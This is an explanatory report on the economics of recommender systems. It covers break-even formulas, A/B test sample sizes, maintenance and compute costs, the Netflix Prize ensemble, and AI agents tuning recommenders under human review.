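| The existing list is good and current | The existing list is crude or stale | Measured across services, but not within one |
| People already know what they want | People are browsing | Partly measured |

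The evidence that a simple rule can match a learned one is strongest when there is little data about each person, because several studies tracked the same method as people's histories grew. The joke ratings and an experiment by Bohren and colleagues both suggest that simple rules also do well when people have similar tastes. In the experiment, average ratings raised earnings only when participants' tastes were alike. But unusual tastes alone don't ensure that a learned algorithm helps more, since on the German news site, readers with typical tastes gained more from the algorithm.

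No experiment described here varied only the size of the catalogue. Personalisation added far more to Alibaba's home page than to a German news page with a tiny fraction of the choice, but their existing lists also differed in quality. The evidence that personalisation adds less when the existing list is strong has a similar problem, because the news editors who were hard to beat and the neglected list at ARD Mediathek served different audiences. A service could test this by comparing the same personalised list with both a carefully kept list and a neglected one.

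The condition about short-lived items follows from the weight w. An item that lasts a day collects few clicks, so a learned rule has little click data to use before the item expires, while ranking by age needs none. On Zalando's feed of short videos, the first learned model did not beat showing the newest videos first, but a later method that compared images clearly did. The condition therefore applies mainly to systems that learn about each item from clicks.

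A simple rule can match a learned one for people who know what they want. In the model of Aridor and colleagues, someone who strongly prefers one title will play it whatever the page shows. Two live tests fit this explanation. At Zalando, using older customer behaviour measurably helped only people who were browsing, and when Alibaba's home page stopped being personalised, many customers turned to the search bar. In both cases, search words provided much of the personalisation.

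Likewise, a larger model improves on a simple personalised rule only if people's histories contain patterns that the rule misses and there are enough data to estimate them. The Amazon review benchmarks, which contain shortcuts, mostly lack such patterns. At Ekstra Bladet, a simple rule based on each reader's past clicks achieved most of the neural network's gain over popularity ranking.

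## When is a more complex recommender worth its cost?

A more complex recommender is worth its cost when the revenue or other benefit it adds exceeds what the service spends to build, run and maintain it. Much of that cost is about the same for a small service as for a large one, but the benefit grows with the number of users, so an improvement that is profitable for a large service can lose money for a small one.

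### The break-even rule

A service should adopt the complex system if

lift × share of the lift that reaches revenue × users × yearly revenue per user > additional yearly cost.

The costs and benefits of a more complex recommender are both measured against the simpler system it would replace. Suppose two services each earn €20 per user a year, and a better model raises engagement by 4% at both. If revenue rises by a quarter of that percentage, it grows by 1%, or €0.20 per user. A service with 100,000 users then gains €20,000 a year, a fifth of the cost of an engineer at €100,000 a year, while a service with 100 million users gains €20 million, enough to pay for 200 engineers.

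If an even better model gave the small service the full 14% gain over a popularity list that Netflix's researchers estimate for their own system, the service would earn another €70,000 a year, still less than one engineer costs.

The share of an engagement gain that turns into revenue is usually the least certain number in the estimate. When Zalando gave its ranking model a summary of customers' older behaviour, engagement rose by 0.61% and revenue by 0.42%, or about 70% as much. Zalando's improved video feed did not measurably change revenue. With a share anywhere from zero to 70%, a 4% lift would bring the small service between nothing and about €55,000. Revenue also overstates the benefit to a shop, which keeps only its margin. A public broadcaster or a reading app can replace revenue with another goal, such as minutes children spend reading, but it then has to decide how much each minute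 is worth.

Some costs, such as salaries, are mostly fixed, while others grow with use. Separating them gives the number of users a service needs:

users to break even = fixed yearly cost / (gain per user − running cost per user)

If a more complex recommender has fixed costs of €300,000, costs €0.01 per user to run and brings in an extra €0.20 per user, it breaks even at about 1.6 million users. If the running cost is €0.10 per user, it breaks even at 3 million. If the running cost is above €0.20, each additional user increases the loss.

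### What a small service can measure

A small service also has trouble finding out whether the better model is better. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give the usual formula for the number of users each group in an A/B test needs:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains that the 16 comes from the conventions that a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time. The corresponding points on the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

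Suppose 5% of users buy something, so the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A 1% relative rise would take the rate to 5.05%, a difference of 0.0005. The formula gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005², or about 3 million users per group. The service with 100,000 users would need about 60 times as many users to fill both groups.

| | 100,000 users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain if revenue rises 1% | €20,000 | €20 million |
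| Smallest lift in purchases that an even split can reliably detect | 7.8% | 0.25% |

If the small service ran the test anyway, the better model would look worse than the old one about 36% of the time. The result would pass the usual significance test only if the measured lift were above 5%, more than five times the true lift.

The small service could detect the 4% rise in engagement. Kuaishou's published tests suggest that the standard deviation of time spent is about 1.3 times the average, and at that ratio, 17,000 users per group are enough. But the service would still have to guess how much of that increase carried over to revenue.

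Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have run large testing programmes, report that typical improvements are below 1% and rarely above 2 or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search ranking over 18 months raised bookings by 6% in total, and the average successful one added 0.3%. Detecting a 0.3% relative improvement in a 5% purchase rate would take about 34 million users per group.

### Upkeep

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, argues that machine-learning systems are relatively quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. An engineer can often change one part of an ordinary program without touching the rest, but a learned model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter how much the model relies on all the others.

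Sculley and colleagues give the example of a shop that changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, leaves both the old and new numbers in the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still uses for some products. They also estimate that a mature system can end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% code that moves data in and out of the model.

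Some failures go unnoticed because the model keeps producing reasonable lists. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide for Google's engineers, describes a data table at the Google Play app store that went six months without an update. Updating it raised the install rate by 2%, more than most new models add. The German news site whose algorithm looked for clicks in the wrong year had a similar fault.

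Generative recommenders need a lot of upkeep. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that Kuaishou built to run them, because neither its existing recommender software nor software for language models was suitable. The new software updates the models' weights up to 107 times a minute while people use the app. Engineers also have to refresh the codes that identify videos when the catalogue changes, and have used about 20 versions of the procedure that picks candidates. A small service could update far less often, but it would still need someone to notice when an update fails.

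Simple rules need maintenance too. Zinkevich calls a complex heuristic "unmaintainable" and advises engineers to replace it with a learned model once they have data. A learned model can therefore be easier to maintain than a short formula that has gathered dozens of exceptions.

### Computing and energy

Running a modern recommender costs very little per request if the hardware is busy. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that a generative model with 160 million parameters handles more than 500 requests a second on one Nvidia L20 GPU on Kuaishou's advertising platform. *InferenceBench* (2026) uses a rental price of $1.99 an hour for an H100, a more powerful GPU. At that price and 500 requests a second, a million requests would cost about $1.11. A person who loads 20 lists a day makes 7,300 requests a year, which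 would cost less than one cent.

A small service with 100,000 such users would average 23 requests a second, under 5% of what the GPU can handle. Renting the GPU all year costs about $17,400, or 17 cents per user, which would use up most of the €0.20 gain. The service with 100 million users would need about 46 GPUs on average. Even renting three times that many to cover busy hours would cost about $2.4 million a year, against a gain of €20 million.

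*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how idle capacity affects the cost of running a language model with 8 billion parameters. The GPU cost per token was 126.7 times lower when the GPU processed many requests together instead of one at a time. This was an offline test with all the requests already waiting, so a live service would save less.

A small service can avoid most of the expense by computing its recommendation lists overnight. At 500 lists a second, serving 100,000 users takes under four minutes, and renting the hardware for an hour each night costs about $730 a year. The lists would not reflect what users did that day, which is a bigger drawback for a news site than for a furniture store.

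Training adds to the bill. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Green Recommender Systems*, measured the electricity that 23 recommenders used on 13 public datasets by plugging the computers into a power meter. One run used on average:

| Method | Electricity per run |
|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | 0.007 kWh |
| Nearest-neighbour method | 0.04 kWh |
| MacridVAE, a neural network | 1.79 kWh |

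In one study, deep-learning models used about eight times as much electricity as traditional ones and were no more accurate on average. The models ran with default settings. Tuning might have changed their accuracy, but it would also have widened the energy gap. Trying 16 settings five times each would take 143 kWh for MacridVAE, a deep-learning model, and 2.4 kWh for a nearest-neighbour method.

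At an assumed €0.30 per kWh, those searches would cost about €43 and €0.72. Electricity costs will therefore hardly affect a small service's decision, though they can matter at a company that retrains very large models every hour.

Simple methods can use more electricity than complex ones. One version of matrix factorisation needed almost none to train, but used 0.28 kWh each time it produced recommendation lists for every user, compared with 0.04 kWh for MacridVAE. By the eighth round, matrix factorisation had used more in total. If MacridVAE needed retraining before each round, matrix factorisation would use far less electricity overall.

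A more complex model can also reduce costs. *ROCS* (2026) describes a design at Meta that reuses part of the calculation for a user across all the items it scores. On a short-video ranking model, it cut computing by 32% and raised the main measure by 0.04%. A saving that large could justify the change on its own. *WeGR* (2026) reports that generative models can also save money when they replace older parts.

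When a team compares several sizes of model, it should compare the extra gain from each increase in size with the extra cost. *SepLRM* (2026) found that longer histories and deeper models kept improving accuracy, but each added unit of computing improved it by less. Suppose a medium model adds €10 million a year for €2 million, and a large one adds €11 million for €5 million. The large model brings in more than twice its cost, but the extra €3 million spent on it adds only €1 million.

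### The Netflix Prize ensemble

Netflix paid $1 million for the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, an ensemble of several hundred models, but never put it into production. The company tested some of the new methods offline and concluded that the additional accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting them into use, according to FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012).

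The prize money was already spent, so the relevant cost was that of building and maintaining the ensemble. SmartData Collective reports that Netflix did adopt two algorithms from the contest, a form of matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine (an early kind of neural network). Netflix judged the full ensemble on offline accuracy, so its decision is not evidence of what the ensemble would have added with live users.

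Ensembles still increase energy use much more than accuracy. In *Ensembles at Any Cost?*, Nitschke, Wegmeth and Beel (2026) ran 93 experiments on four public datasets, comparing ensembles of traditional methods with the best single model. The ensembles were 0.3 to 5.7% more accurate but used 19 to 2,549% more energy. On a dataset of anime ratings, a 1.2% improvement in accuracy took 21 times the energy. Another group of ensembles ran out of memory on the same data. Combining only a few of the best models was the most efficient approach, similar to Netflix's choice to use two.

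### What coding agents and hosted models change

Engineers' time has long limited how fast companies can improve recommenders. *AgentX* (2026), from Kuaishou, describes release cycles that take weeks and a pace that depends on the number of engineers. Several companies now give part of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next.

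AI agents can do a lot of tuning cheaply. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one H100 GPU and 12 hours to improve six published recommenders, and offline scores rose by 16.1% on average. Renting the GPU for one attempt would cost about $24, plus language model fees. Most of the gains came from adjusting settings, changing the training procedure and combining models, and few from new ideas. The agents improved generative recommenders by 29% but click prediction by only 3%. On a task that combined search and recommendation, five of the seven agents made the system worse.

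A model that improves a lot from a weak start may still score below a simple rule. On Amazon beauty products, one agent raised the NDCG@10 of TIGER, a generative recommender, from 0.033 to 0.048. The pair-counting rule that Spotify's researchers tested on beauty products scored 0.064, although the two set-ups may differ. Agents can tune simple methods just as easily, so a team should have them improve the simple baseline as well.

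Agents have also improved live systems at large companies. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, let agents work for 31 days on the Meta model that suggests searches when someone taps the search bar. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a live test, the resulting model raised the number of searches by 0.23% (margin of error 0.08% to 0.38%), but the suggestions took longer to appear.

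The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $716,000 at $1.99 an hour. If a quarter of a similar lift in engagement carried over to revenue, the service with 100 million users would gain about €1.15 million a year and the service with 100,000 users €1,150. People still chose the goal and reviewed the final model. An earlier version of the agents had optimized a click-prediction measure that did not track live results, and engineers had to replace it.

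Agents may reduce upkeep too. Meta's *CORAL* (2026) adjusts a live recommender's settings within a fixed operating budget as content and behaviour change, and learns from the measured results. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that agents at YouTube have shortened the time between having an idea and getting data on it. These agents rely on data systems and live testing that both companies already had, but a small service would have to build them first.

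A small service can also pay another company for each use of a large language model instead of training its own. This removes most of the building cost but can raise the running cost. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), which is about language lessons, not recommendations, projects that a small model trained for the task costs 6.2% as much to serve as a leading hosted model, excluding the cost of training and deploying the small model. For a recommender, the cheapest use of a hosted model is probably to describe each item once, when it enters the catalogue, so that a simple rule can compare the descriptions without calling the model at every visit.

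If these tools cut the fixed costs in the earlier example from €300,000 to €75,000, the break-even point would fall from about 1.6 million users to 400,000. A test would still need as many users as before, so a service with 400,000 users could cover the cost of a better model but would have only about one-fifteenth of the users needed to confirm a 1% rise in purchases.

### Starting with a simple rule

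Many practitioners advise teams to start without machine learning. In *The First Rule of Machine Learning*, Yan notes that a learned system needs data, a reliable way to process them and good labels, so he usually builds the first version without machine learning. Zinkevich suggests simple rules, such as ranking apps by number of installs, and estimates that if machine learning would double a metric, a simple rule would achieve half of that gain.

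The estimate is a rule of thumb, and results vary. In Netflix's simulation, the popularity list closed only a quarter of the gap between random titles and the 2025 system, while matrix factorisation closed three quarters. A simple rule that uses personal history can get much closer to a complex system's results than one list for everyone, as one did at Ekstra Bladet.

A heuristic that stays in use also serves as a comparison for every later model. Zinkevich writes that a team should choose the heuristic if it beats a sophisticated algorithm on all the measures that matter for a launch. He also warns that personalisation often adds less than teams expect, because clicks and time spent mostly measure popularity.

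The main objection to waiting is the cost. In the earlier example, each month without the better model costs the large service about €1.7 million and the small one about €1,700. A team that waits also learns later how to run such a system, and meanwhile it adds exceptions to its rule that are hard to remove.

A service can delay building a model without losing data, however. Zinkevich tells teams to start recording what users do before they design a model, partly because it is easier to get users' permission early. If the service also records what it showed each person and shows a few items at random, it can later train and test a model on those records. The objection is a good reason for a large service to replace the simple rule within months, but a small service loses little by waiting until it has enough users to benefit.

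### A sequence of tests

A team can add complexity in steps and stop when the next one no longer pays:

1. Tune a simple rule. The team should test how fast items lose rank with age, whether to rank by popularity or by the share of people who liked an item, and whether separate lists for each country or language do better.
2. Add a simple personalised method, such as nearest neighbours, the linear model EASE, or a rule that matches items to past clicks. It should get as much tuning as any later model.
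3. Add new information about users and items. Zinkevich recommends this once gains level off, and at Netflix richer information improved the latest model more than a larger size did.
4. Try a larger model, if the service has the conditions that favour one, such as a big catalogue and long histories.

The team should judge each step up in complexity by its effect on the whole service and keep an older system running as a third test group. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a 15-day test of this kind in autumn 2026 on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. Sales with a new generative model were 3.4% higher than with the existing generative model and 25.3% higher than with a traditional recommender. Sales with the existing generative model were therefore about 21% higher than with the traditional recommender, so most of the gain came from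 that earlier step.

A holdback can then measure the combined effect of several steps. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* recommends keeping 1 to 5% of users on the old version for weeks or months. It warns that the comparison fails if any team forgets to exclude these users from its changes. It also says that a team running five experiments a quarter probably doesn't need a holdback. GrowthBook, which makes testing software, reports that at Airbnb the gains measured separately added up to twice the gain a holdback measured. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* mentions changes that each looked positive on their own but did harm together.

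Long holdbacks sometimes show larger gains than short tests. Tencent tested a generative source of candidates for two weeks and then kept a holdback group. *TGR* (2026) reports that the long-term gains were larger and steadier than the first estimates. One likely reason is that the live system gradually collected training data that better matched what it was showing.

A smaller service needs to hold back a larger share of its users. With 100 million users, a 5% holdback can reliably detect a relative lift of about 0.6% in a 5% purchase rate. With 10 million users, the same holdback can reliably detect only lifts of about 1.8% or more, so the service should split its users evenly, which lowers that minimum to 0.8%. An even split keeps half the users from a possible improvement, so it should last only as long as the measurement needs.

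An inconclusive test can still be enough to make the decision. Suppose the service with 10 million users earns €20 a year from each and measures a revenue lift of 0.1% from a larger model, with a margin of error of 0.55 percentage points. The highest plausible lift is 0.65%, or €1.3 million a year. If the larger model costs €2 million a year, the service should keep the simpler one without running a longer test.
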